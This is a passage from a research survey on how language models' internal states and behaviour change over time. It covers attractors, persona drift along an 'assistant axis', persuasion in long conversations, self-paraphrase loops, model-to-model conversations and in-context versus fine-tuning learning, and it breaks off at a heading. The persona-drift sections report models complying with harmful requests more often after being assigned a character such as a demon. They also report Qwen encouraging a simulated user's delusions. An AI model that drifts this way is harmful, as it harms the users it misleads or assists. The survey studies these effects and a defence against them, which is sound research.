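Reversals don't rule out an attractor either. Under the rule s(t+1) = −0.5 s(t), a state that starts at 8 moves to −4, then 2, then −1. Each step goes in the opposite direction from the last, but the state still converges on 0.

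The two studies also measured different things, so both sets of observations can be correct.

| | Chytas and Singh | Anderson |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Across layers | Across tokens |
| States compared | Different prompts on one subject | Successive tokens in one chain of thought |
| Layer | Mostly intermediate | Last |
| Measure | Distance between states | Angle between steps |

The hidden states of prompts about programming can cluster at layer 19, while the last-layer state changes sharply from one word to the next because it has to specify the next token.

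Anderson tested a prediction on new data. A small network predicted the hidden state at the end of the reasoning from the hidden state at the end of the prompt and the first step after it. On a legal classification task, a trained decoder could read the right answer from the predicted state 63.6% of the time, 10 percentage points better than the baselines. This shows that part of the outcome is predictable early, as Cox and colleagues also found. But the network predicts only the final state, so the result doesn't show whether the hidden state moves there smoothly or in a zigzag.

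To show that a concept is an attractor, researchers would have to push a hidden state out of its cluster at one layer and check whether later layers bring it back. The story experiments by Bigelow and colleagues came close to this test. Later layers cancelled single-layer pushes along a probe's direction but not pushes along the difference between two averages. Any pull back therefore depends on the direction of the push, and nobody has yet mapped which directions the later layers correct.

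## Where do long conversations take a model's views and behaviour?

The views a model expresses can settle or drift during a long conversation. Geng and colleagues measured these views by asking a model the same questions before and after a task that filled its context. In two of the tasks, another model tried to change the first model's views, either in a debate or with a single persuasion technique over ten rounds. The questions for these tasks were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model accepted and another refused. In the other two tasks, the model read texts of up to 80,000 words connected with political and historical figures, or researched these figures on the web. For these, it answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control.

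The table shows the percentage of stated positions that changed, then the percentage of changed choices between actions that each implied a position.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
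| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

The high rates for debate and persuasion partly reflect the choice of questions, since models already disagreed about many of them. Stated positions and actions often changed by different amounts. In debates, GPT-5 changed its stated positions more than its actions, while Claude did the opposite. Most changes in stated positions came in the first few rounds of persuasion, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

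Reading a political text generally moved stated positions towards the politics of that text. GPT-5 initially gave conservative answers to 21.6% of the questions. This share rose by 7.2 percentage points after conservative texts and fell by 1.4 after progressive ones. These net shifts are much smaller than the 13.5% of answers that changed, so roughly a third of the changes must have gone against the text, and some of the changes therefore reflect unstable answers rather than persuasion.

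Geng and colleagues also tested whether specific passages caused the shift. For a selection of texts and questions, they masked the 200 sentences most closely related to each question. Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts, the same share as with the full text. The researchers conclude that the overall framing matters more than the relevant information. But those 200 sentences alone also changed 90% of the answers, so either part of the text was enough to cause the shift.

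### Drift away from the assistant

A model's manner can change along with its views. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for such changes in the hidden states of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters and answer the same 240 questions as each one. They then averaged the hidden states over the answers that a judge model considered in character. The characters differed most along a direction with consultants and reviewers at one end and ghosts, bards and tricksters at the other. The model's ordinary manner lay close to the consultants. The assistant axis is a simpler version of this direction:

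v = (average hidden state as the ordinary assistant) − (average hidden state over the other characters)

The researchers had other models play the user for up to 15 turns to find out which conversations move a model along the axis. Helping with coding and writing kept all three models near the assistant end. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them much further away.

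The content of the user's latest message predicted where a model's reply would fall on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but hardly predicted the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). If each emotional message had pushed the model a little further from its previous position, the message should have predicted the change. The drift therefore seems to continue because the user keeps writing the same kind of message, not because earlier drift adds up. The user's messages also respond to the model's replies, so the drift may result from the interaction between them rather than from the model alone.

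Models are more likely to give harmful answers after drifting from the assistant persona. Lu and colleagues assigned the model a character in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the model complied (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). Compliance also depended on the character. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant end, but the model complied more often when playing the demon.

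The researchers then limited the movement with a rule they call activation capping. With v scaled to length 1 and a chosen minimum τ, the rule changes a hidden state h to

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5 and h has a component of 3 along the axis, the rule adds 2v to bring the component up to 5. It leaves a component of 6 unchanged. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a harmful character, and scores on four tests of ability did not fall. The researchers chose these settings using the same tests, so the benefit may be smaller on new prompts. When they replayed a conversation in which Qwen had encouraged a simulated user's delusions about AI sentience, the capped model responded more cautiously.

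Lu and colleagues also describe an "Assistant attractor". In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information, and a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back to the assistant range. It then refused a request for a fake passport in half of the runs. An attractor would pull the model back after a small disturbance even without those questions. In this case the questions alone may have brought it back, as the finding about the latest message would suggest.

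### Why earlier behaviour tends to continue

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, asked whether a model that has just refused a request, made something up or given in to the user is likely to do so again. Three open-weight models answered series of similar questions, and the researchers recorded whether each answer showed the behaviour. Their measure of persistence is the sum of two probabilities:

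P(present now | present before) + P(absent now | absent before)

The sum is 1 if the previous answer makes no difference. On one set of harmful requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after a different response. They therefore continued not to refuse 67% of the time, and the sum was 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. The average sum over six datasets was 1.31. Refusal persisted most and made-up answers least.

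Similar questions could produce this pattern on their own, because a model that refuses one request will probably refuse another much like it. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that the topic kept changing, most of the persistence disappeared. They conclude that history has less influence when a conversation is incoherent, but the result fits equally well with the persistence having come from similar questions.

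To separate the two, the researchers held the question fixed and compared Llama-3.1-8B's answers after different earlier behaviour. The sums ranged from 1.03 to 1.20 across the six datasets and averaged 1.10. So earlier behaviour does affect later answers, but similar questions probably account for much of the original 1.31.

Simhi and colleagues describe conversational history as a geometric trap. They measured the angle between a model's average hidden states with and without each behaviour. Behaviours with larger angles tended to persist more (a rank correlation of 0.78 across 18 combinations of model and dataset). The angles were 34 to 67 degrees for refusal and 6 to 14 degrees for made-up answers. But shuffling the questions removed most of the persistence while leaving the angles about the same, so a large angle is not enough to make a behaviour persist.

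### Feeding a model its own text

Feeding a model's output back to it as its next input removes the user's influence. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The versions soon began to alternate. In one example, GPT-4o-mini called a parliamentary filibuster a "safeguard" in one round, a "protection" in the next, and then a "safeguard" again. The researchers scored this pattern as 1 minus the average edit distance between each version and the one two rounds earlier, so an exact two-step cycle scores 1. On English sentences, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60.

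A two-step cycle can arise because the model sees only the latest version and must change its wording. If B is the most likely rewording of A, and A is the most likely rewording of B, the text will alternate between them. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and required the new one to differ from both, the cycle grew to three steps, as this explanation predicts.

The cycles also survived disturbance. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after every round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, though swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Alternating between four models, or four prompts, did not remove the cycles. This is reasonable evidence for an attractor, although the researchers disturbed the text continually instead of disturbing it once and checking whether it returned to the same cycle. They also kept the most probable of ten candidates in each round,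 which favours repetition.

*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) looked for exact repeats over 50 rounds. When the models always chose the most probable token, they usually began repeating one sentence or a short cycle of sentences within a few rounds. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue".

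In this setting, the chain must eventually return to an earlier sentence and then cycle forever, because the same input always gives the same output and there are finitely many possible sentences. The informative result is therefore how soon this happens. When the models instead chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, they produced many more distinct sentences. Whole paragraphs rarely repeated within 50 rounds, although individual sentences did. These results show that chains repeat themselves, but a chain that does so may not return to the same cycle after a disturbance.

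### How large a push does lasting change take?

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, tested the effect of disturbances on 30-step loops, mainly with GPT-4o-mini. The main version appended each output to a growing transcript. At one step in each loop, Kaplanski inserted text written to look like a natural continuation. Kaplanski then grouped the loops by their text embeddings, vectors that a separate model computes from finished text.

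| Memory of the loop | Outcome at the last step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last 12,000 characters | In a different group from an undisturbed copy | 50% with about 40 tokens, levelling off near 67% |
| Last 12,000 characters | Pushed out of its group and still outside it | About 36% with 400 tokens |
| Full transcript | Pushed out of its group and still outside it | 50% with about 400 tokens, 75 to 80% with 1,500 |
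| Full transcript | Pushed into a new group and still in that group | About 50% with 1,500 tokens |

The first row overstates the effect of a small insertion. Two copies of the same loop with no inserted text ended in different groups about 35% of the time because of random sampling. At 40 tokens, the inserted text therefore accounts for only about 15 of the 50 percentage points.

When each output instead replaces the context, inserted text becomes the entire state, so the loop almost always switches, whatever the model would have done. When the model received the inserted text for one step but the loop did not store it, only 12 to 32% of loops switched.

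Most small pushes failed to produce lasting change, as expected near an attractor. But in the loops with limited memory, the inserted text was usually no longer in memory by the end, so these loops may have recovered for that reason and not because an attractor pulled them back. And if a third of undisturbed pairs end up in different groups, the boundaries between the groups can't be very firm.

### Two models in conversation

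A conversation between two models is also a loop. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates between models on 20 controversial topics. They first paired each model with a copy of itself and compared text embeddings of the replies rather than hidden states. The replies started out similar across models, then moved towards a different region of the embedding space for each model.

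They measured how separate these regions were by dividing the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest rival by the spread of its own replies. The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and the researchers take any score above 1 as a sign of separation. However, the score can't fall below 1. If W_A and W_B are the two models' spreads and D is the distance between their centres, it equals

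1 + (W_B + D²) / W_A

Two models with the same centre and spread would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash scored far above it. The controls are better evidence for regions specific to each model, because these regions also appeared when neither copy had a side to defend, and with another embedding method. Repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places.

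Ko and Geiping then paired different models. They drew a line from where a model ends up when talking to a copy of itself to where its partner ends up when talking to its own copy, and measured how far along that line the model moved. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 27% of the way on average, and GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. Models also moved away from the line by about 80% of its length, so they did not simply end up between the two points.

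Chance differences between runs inflate the measured pull, because the model's own end point is used to calculate both the movement and the line. A model whose endings vary more can therefore appear more easily influenced. The style of the replies does suggest a real influence, since models paired with Haiku commented more on the conversation itself, as Haiku does when talking to a copy of itself.

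Conversations end in these similar regions, but nobody has shown that the regions are attractors, which a model would return to after being disturbed. Adding a conversation partner is one way to disturb a model, but Ko and Geiping did not then remove the partner to see whether the model returned.

The best-known ending of this kind is "spiritual bliss", which Anthropic described as an attractor state in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Ko and Geiping report that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages made mostly of symbols.

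*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) found the pattern in models from other companies too. In each conversation, two copies of a model exchanged 60 messages with no set task. Four of the seven models (Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) reached the spiritual stage before the halfway point and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. Because nothing disturbed the conversations, the result shows only that they ended similarly, as in Ko and Geiping's debates.

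With the finished dialogue in their context, models described the world as better and safer than before, and most of those with room to improve gave safe responses to harmful requests noticeably more often. The spiritual content may not be the cause, because a dialogue about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer.

### Competing explanations

Ko and Geiping cite the writer Scott Alexander's explanation that each copy reflects a slightly stronger version of the other's tendencies. A tendency that grows by only 10% with each message is about 17 times as strong after 30 messages. But not every tendency grows this way. When Ko and Geiping let copies of a model discuss a topic without assigned sides, the copies' opinions settled at different levels and did not become steadily more extreme.

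Repetition is another possible explanation, since text in the context makes similar text more likely. Wang and colleagues attribute their paraphrase cycles to models reinforcing their own output. However, a model in the basic paraphrase loop can't copy earlier versions of the text because it never sees them, so the reversible rewording described above explains those cycles better. Repetition is more plausible in conversations, where the model sees the whole transcript. It would also help explain why Kaplanski's disturbances lasted longer when the loop kept all the earlier text.

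Neither mechanism explains why different models end up on different topics. A plausible explanation is the character a model acquires in post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later tests on Claude models, reports 200 conversations for each model under the same set-up. Consciousness was the most common topic for Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations), performativity for Opus 4.6 (46%) and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (50%). The last result matches the habit Ko and Geiping found in Haiku's debates.

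Steering results suggest why some conversations end spiritually. When Lu and colleagues pushed Llama and Gemma far from the assistant end of the axis, both began to write mystical, poetic prose. A conversation without a user or a task might move a model in the same direction. This fits an account in which feedback keeps the conversation moving and the model's character determines where it goes. But the models compared in these studies also differ in size and original training data, so we can't yet attribute the differences between their endings to post-training alone.

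## Is reading a text equivalent to being trained on it?

Like fine-tuning, a conversation can change a model's answers, but it leaves the weights unchanged. Several research groups have asked whether the two processes are equivalent, and in one narrow sense they are. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that removing the context and changing a weight matrix by the right amount leaves a transformer block's output exactly the same.

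### The identity

Let a be the attention block's output at the last token when the model sees only a query, and a′ its output when the model also sees the context. The feed-forward block begins by multiplying this vector by a weight matrix W. To reproduce the effect of the context without the context, W needs a change ΔW such that

(W + ΔW)a = Wa′,  or  ΔW a = W(a′ − a)

Because aᵀa equals the squared length ‖a‖², one solution is

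ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column vector times a row vector. It has the smallest sum of squared entries of any solution, and it has no effect on inputs perpendicular to a.

Suppose W is the identity matrix, a = (1, 0) and a′ = (1, 2). Then a′ − a = (0, 2) and ‖a‖² = 1, so ΔW has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). The new matrix W + ΔW has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 1), and multiplying it by a gives (1, 2), which equals Wa′.

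In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the feed-forward block through the residual stream, so the full theorem needs a second change, to a vector that the block adds at the end. Dherin and colleagues checked the theorem on a ten-layer transformer, and the two computations differed by about one millionth.

Later work removed most of the proof's simplifications. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, December 2025) extended the proof to every position in the text, every block and the normalisation steps that real transformers use. Each position gets its own change to W, still of rank one. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) covered whole networks in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, including designs such as Gemma that have no added vector to change. They adjusted Gemma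 3 and Falcon models layer by layer. Without the prompt, the adjusted models gave nearly the same token probabilities as the originals did with it.

### Why the identity reveals little about learning

The same trick works with single numbers. If an input rises from 2 to 3, multiplying it by a weight w gives 3w. Keeping the input at 2 and raising the weight to 1.5w gives the same result. Any change in a matrix's input can likewise be described as a change in the matrix. The identity therefore holds for any prompt, even a meaningless one, and for a network with random weights, as Dherin and colleagues point out. It also holds when a recurrent layer replaces attention, although such networks learn poorly from context.

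The network never computes or stores this change. To find it, Goldwaser and colleagues had to run the model with the full context and record each layer's output, then repeat the procedure for every new token. The patch describes the effect of reading the context, so it can't replace the reading.

A patch made for one query also fails on others. In the example, suppose a second query gives (0, 1) without the context and (2, 1) with it. The first patch leaves (0, 1) unchanged, so the second query needs a different one. A matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) works for both queries. But if a third query gives (1, 1) without the context, this matrix turns it into (3, 3), even if the context would have produced a different result.

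Experiments can test whether a single fixed change to a model's weights at least approximates the effect of a context. Dherin and colleagues fitted one such change, which they call a "thought patch", to as many as 100 queries at once, and it worked better on new queries when they fitted it to more of them. But they tested a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, a much simpler task than answering questions about a document.

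Dherin and colleagues also write the successive changes, one per context token, as steps of gradient descent. They acknowledge that this is partly algebra, since any series of changes can be written this way if each step may have its own loss. Their comparison with actual fine-tuning is more informative. On regression problems, the implicit changes reduced the error at a similar rate to those made by fine-tuning and pointed in similar directions.

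### Do transformers carry out gradient descent in context?

A stronger claim is that the network's ordinary computation runs a learning algorithm on the examples in its context. For linear regression, it is easy to see how this could work. Suppose the context contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), and a predictor y = wx starts at w = 0. One step of gradient descent on half the summed squared error gives

w = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

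and the prediction for a new x is

wx = η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢx)

An attention head without the normalising step computes the same sum if its query is x, its keys are the xᵢ and its values are the ηyᵢ. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.2, w becomes 2, and the prediction for x = 3 is 6.

Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) constructed transformer weights that do this. Researchers are less sure which algorithm trained transformers use, even for regression. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) reviews earlier findings that some simplified transformers learn a form of gradient descent that scales its steps differently in different directions. It also cites evidence for Newton-type methods, which use the curvature of the loss as well.

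In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argued that language models implicitly perform gradient descent when they learn in context. They showed that attention can be rewritten in a form that resembles this, and reported that in-context learning behaved like fine-tuning in several respects on real tasks. Similar behaviour is weak evidence for a shared algorithm, however, because any two methods that learn the same task will behave somewhat alike.

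Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, disputed the claim. The transformers in the regression studies were trained only on lists of regression examples, whereas language models acquire in-context learning from ordinary text. Von Oswald's construction would also require more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero, and LLaMA-7B's matrices are far less sparse.

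Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news items in ten different orders, and the order affected the model's predictions. Order makes no difference to gradient descent on the whole set, which averages over the items. In-context learning could still work like gradient descent on one example at a time, which also depends on order. But across several datasets and numbers of examples, in-context learning and fine-tuning changed the model's output probabilities in different ways.

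These comparisons involved fine-tuning the whole model or selected parts of it, so a language model could still be running gradient descent on some other internal quantity. Shen and colleagues call the equivalence an open hypothesis. Outside regression tasks, the evidence for it consists of loose similarities, and the most direct tests count against it.

### Memories that change as the model reads

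In some networks, reading does involve a learning rule. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes a family of networks in which fixed "slow" weights update a matrix of "fast" weights, the network's short-term memory, at each token.

The simplest version adds the product vkᵀ for each new key k and value v. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) proposed the delta rule instead, an error-correcting method from 1960. As in the hybrid models of the first section, the layer writes only the difference between the new value and the one its memory W already returns:

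W(t) = W(t−1) + β[v − W(t−1)k]kᵀ

The network sets the writing strength β, between 0 and 1, for each token. Suppose the key (1, 0) stands for "director of Halden Ferries", the value (1, 0) for Lind and the value (0, 1) for Berg. The memory starts empty. The network reads that Lind is the director and later reads the correction.

| Rule | Value returned after "Lind" | Value returned after "Berg" |
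|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Delta rule, β = 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.5) |

Addition leaves a blend of the two directors. The delta rule replaces Lind with Berg at full strength, and moves the stored value halfway from Lind to Berg at half strength. A fact stored under a perpendicular key, such as (0, 1), would not change. But a memory whose keys have d numbers can hold only d perpendicular keys. In a text with more than d facts, some keys must overlap, so writing one fact changes others.

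The delta rule is a step of gradient descent on ½‖v − Wk‖², so for these layers, reading is literally training. It trains a small memory that learns to return values for keys and starts empty again with the next text. The weights that hold the model's general knowledge do not change.

### Training on the text while reading it

Test-time training applies a training rule to a model's main weights during use. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called TTT-E2E, in which the model reads about 1,000 tokens, takes a gradient step on its errors in predicting them, and continues reading with the new weights. Attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens, so older text can influence the model only through information carried forward in the weights and the attention window. The updates change a feed-forward block in each of the last quarter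 of the layers. Each of these layers also has a second feed-forward block, which stays frozen to protect earlier knowledge.

A model has to be prepared to benefit from updating its weights on a text. During the model's original training, TTT-E2E performs the same updates on each training text and adjusts the starting weights so that the model predicts well after the updates. In a small transformer without attention, updates after this preparation brought predictions over 128 tokens close to those of a transformer with full attention. Without the preparation, the updates hardly helped.

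The main experiments used models with 3 billion weights, trained on 164 billion tokens. At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E processed its input 2.7 times faster than full attention and predicted the text of books slightly better. Its advantage in prediction held steady as the texts got longer, while two recurrent designs, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, fell behind. However, most of this advantage came from the early tokens, and it was present before the first update, so some of it must come from better starting weights rather than from learning while reading. At 8,000 tokens, training was 3.4 times slower than for full attention.

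The drawback is a loss of exact recall. To test this, Tandon and colleagues hid a pass-key in a long irrelevant text and asked the model for it. The last column, calculated from the window size, gives the share of the text that attention can still reach.

| Length of text | Full attention | Window only | TTT-E2E | Share within window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
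| 16,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 50% |
| 32,000 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 25% |
| 64,000 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 12.5% |
| 128,000 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 6% |

TTT-E2E found the pass-key about as often as expected for a model that can find it only inside the window. Training on the text made later words easier to predict but did not store an arbitrary string the model had seen once.

*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) avoids this loss by keeping full attention and adding weight changes. Its method, TTT-NTP, works on released models after a short period of further training. After the model reads a prompt, TTT-NTP changes the last matrix in each selected feed-forward block so that the activations at each position better predict the hidden state at the next one. The model answers with the changed matrices, and the software then restores the originals.

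The average score on 13 long-context tasks, many of which require exact retrieval, rose by 2.9 to 4.1 points in four models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The same further training without the weight changes lowered the scores of the three larger models, so the extra training does not explain the gain. Scores did not rise at every text length. Qwen3-4B gained 11.7 points at 16,000 tokens but lost 3.5 at 4,000, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 1.7 at 4,000.

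On real documents, the weight changes added only 4 correct answers out of 215 for Llama and 6 for Mistral-7B. The total gains over the released models were larger, at 12 and 8, but further training alone accounted for 8 and 2 of those.

How the method writes also matters. When Ouyang and colleagues left out a step that corrects for activation patterns recurring throughout the prompt, those patterns dominated the change, and Llama's average score was 12.6. The full method scored 59.7 and the released model scored 55.8.

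Storing a text in the weights also has a practical drawback, because each user then needs a different version of the model. *Latent Context Compilation* (Li, Zhou and Xu, 2026) therefore uses training to produce a better context. A small temporary add-on is trained to compress a long text into artificial tokens, one for every sixteen tokens in the original, and is then discarded. The unchanged model reads the artificial tokens through attention, as it would any others.

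### What a model can infer from a fact

Ordinary training also makes rank-one changes. If a layer computes Wa, one token of training text changes the matrix by

ΔW = −ηgaᵀ

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The row vector aᵀ appears here just as it does in the identity of Dherin and colleagues. The difference is that training stores its change, while the effect of a context is worked out afresh for each query. When a later question produces a different input b, the stored change contributes in proportion to aᵀb, which can be close to zero. Real training combines many such changes across layers and tokens, but the sketch suggests why a trained fact may be hard to reach from an unfamiliar direction.

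The best-known case is the failure on reversed descriptions of celebrities, covered in the first section. Lampinen and colleagues tested other inferences with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They took a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced its words with invented ones, so that the model could not rely on what it already knew. For example, the model should infer from "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony" that gruds are rony.

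The model did better on reversals and such two-step inferences with the documents in its context than after fine-tuning on them. It even did somewhat better on reworded versions of the trained facts. But the advantage almost vanished when the only fact given about a category was which larger category it belonged to, and the model had to infer everything else from that.

Fine-tuning can work better than in-context learning when the task is to learn a pattern from many examples. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave 18 models up to 1,024 strings from artificial grammars. They tested whether each model then gave new grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with small errors. Fine-tuning generally did better on the grammar used in training, and the two methods did equally well on related grammars. This doesn't contradict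 Lampinen and colleagues, who tested a different task, drawing a conclusion from two sentences.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared the probabilities that models assigned to the same strings under the two methods. The probabilities agreed fairly well when the models had only partly learned the grammar, but diverged as performance improved under both methods. If reading were equivalent to training, the probabilities should not have diverged with more data.

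The remedies mostly use either reading or training to improve the other. When Lampinen and colleagues added inferences drawn in context to the training data, as the first section described, fine-tuning often worked better than reading the documents in context. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) tries to make gradient updates act more like prompts. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) lets the fine-tuned model reason before answering, which could help because any fact the model writes down is then in its context. The paper identifies strict reversals as a difficult case. *Latent learning* (2025) proposes an episodic memory, a store of past experiences that the model can reuse, to complement what it has learned in its weights.

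Jang, Kim and Lee's experiments with invented facts provide the most direct evidence that a network's state during training matters. While a model learned from plain statements, they shifted its hidden state towards the state produced by a differently worded request. They calculated this shift from other facts and removed it before testing. With the same training sentences, accuracy on another wording, not used to calculate the shift, rose from 2.4% to 94.3% in Pythia-410M and from 48.2% to 99.3% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Rewriting 5% of the facts as requests, without any shift, achieved only 72%.

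## How does training on new text alter what a model already knows?

A training step on one text changes weights that the model also uses to answer other questions, so those answers can change too. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) uses an equation that splits this effect into three factors.

### One training step, three factors

Suppose a model takes a training step on question u, whose correct answer is y. For another question o with a one-token answer, the log probabilities of the possible answers change by approximately

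Δ log p(o) = −η A(o) K(o, u) G(u)

Here p(o) is the list of probabilities the model gives to the possible answers to o, and η is the size of the step.

The error, G(u) = p(u) − e(y), is the difference between the model's current probabilities for u and the target e(y), which is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others. This error drives the update and shrinks as the model learns the answer.

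The similarity, K(o, u) = J(o)J(u)ᵀ, determines how much of the push reaches o. J(o) holds the derivatives of the output scores for o with respect to every weight, so K is large when the same weight changes would move the scores for both questions. This similarity need not match similarity of meaning. The product aᵀb in the previous section is part of one layer's contribution to K.

The matrix A(o) = I − 1p(o)ᵀ depends on the model's current probabilities p(o), where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. It subtracts the average change in the scores, weighted by those probabilities, from each score's change, because the new probabilities must still sum to one.

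With only two possible answers, Lind and Berg, and a single number k for the similarity, the equation becomes

Δ log p = 2ηkg(1 − p)

where p is the present probability of "Lind" for question o, and g is how far the probability of "Lind" falls short of 1 on the trained question, "Who runs Halden Ferries?". The table uses η = 0.1.

| Question o | g | k | Probability of "Lind" for o |
|---|---|---|---|
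| Who signs Halden's annual report? | 0.80 | 1 | 10% → 11.5% |
| Who runs a rival ferry company? | 0.80 | 0.5 | 10% → 10.7% |
| Who signs the report? (fact almost learned) | 0.05 | 1 | 10% → 10.1% |
| Who signs the report? (answer already likely) | 0.80 | 1 | 90% → 91% |

The equation has no term for whether a change is justified. The step makes "Lind" more likely for the rival company too, only because the model uses some of the same weights to answer both questions. The effects of the tokens in a longer training text add up. The equation holds only for small steps, since all three factors change during training.

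Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, studied a network that recognises handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 made the network more likely to read a 9 as a 4, but hardly changed its reading of a 0. Ren also fine-tuned language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 questions and tracked the probabilities of various responses to 500 of them. Rephrased versions of the trained answer became more probable at first, then less. Their similarity to the trained answer raised their probability until the model's error became small, after which competition for probability lowered it.

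The models also became steadily more likely to answer one training question with the answer to another. The likelihood of similarly styled test answers that were not in the training data rose and then fell, so style alone does not explain the steady rise. Ren suggests that mixing up answers in this way causes some hallucinations, such as code that uses a programming command found only in casual discussion.

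### Why surprising words spread

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measured how far single texts leak. They generated 1,320 texts, each with one of 12 keywords for colours, places, jobs or foods. The texts ranged from plain facts to scrambled words. One made odd claims about hurricanes and ended by associating joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also used "vermilion" for sand, polluted water and human skin. The researchers call this priming and score it as

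priming = average of [P(keyword) after training / P(keyword) before training]

The average covers unrelated test phrases on the same theme, such as "The color of polluted water is".

The researchers trained a model separately on each text by inserting that text into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of other training data. Of the eight properties they measured beforehand, the keyword's probability in its original context best predicted the priming. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and caused very little when it was higher. The pattern appeared in PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models, and three presentations of a text were enough to produce it. Priming was much weaker on other themes. The link with keyword probability was much weaker when the text was only placed in the model's context and not used for training.

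The learning-dynamics equation explains part of this result. A keyword with a probability of 1 in 10 has an error of 0.9, and one with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has an error of 0.99999, so the first training steps are almost the same size for both. But the rarer word needs many more steps to reach 50%, because its log odds must rise by 11.5, compared with 2.2 for the common word. If a fifth of each rise carries over to the test phrases, the odds of the keyword in those phrases increase about 10-fold for the rare word and 1.6-fold for the common one.

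If this reasoning is right, priming should increase smoothly, without a threshold, and priming and memorisation should rise together. They rose together over the first five steps in PaLM-2, but not in Llama or Gemma. Sun and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism.

They found two remedies. The first, called "stepping stones", rewrites a text with intermediate descriptions so that the keyword is less surprising when it appears. On the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, it cut the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. Simply rewording the text or adding its logical consequences helped less. The stepping-stones result is the best evidence that surprise causes priming, because the rewriting changed the keyword's probability but kept the claim.

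The second remedy discards the largest 8% of the weight changes and keeps the rest. In PaLM-2, it reduced priming by a median of 96%. The model memorised the new text almost as well and predicted Wikipedia text no worse. The researchers discovered the remedy by accident and can't yet explain why it works.

### Facts the model half knows

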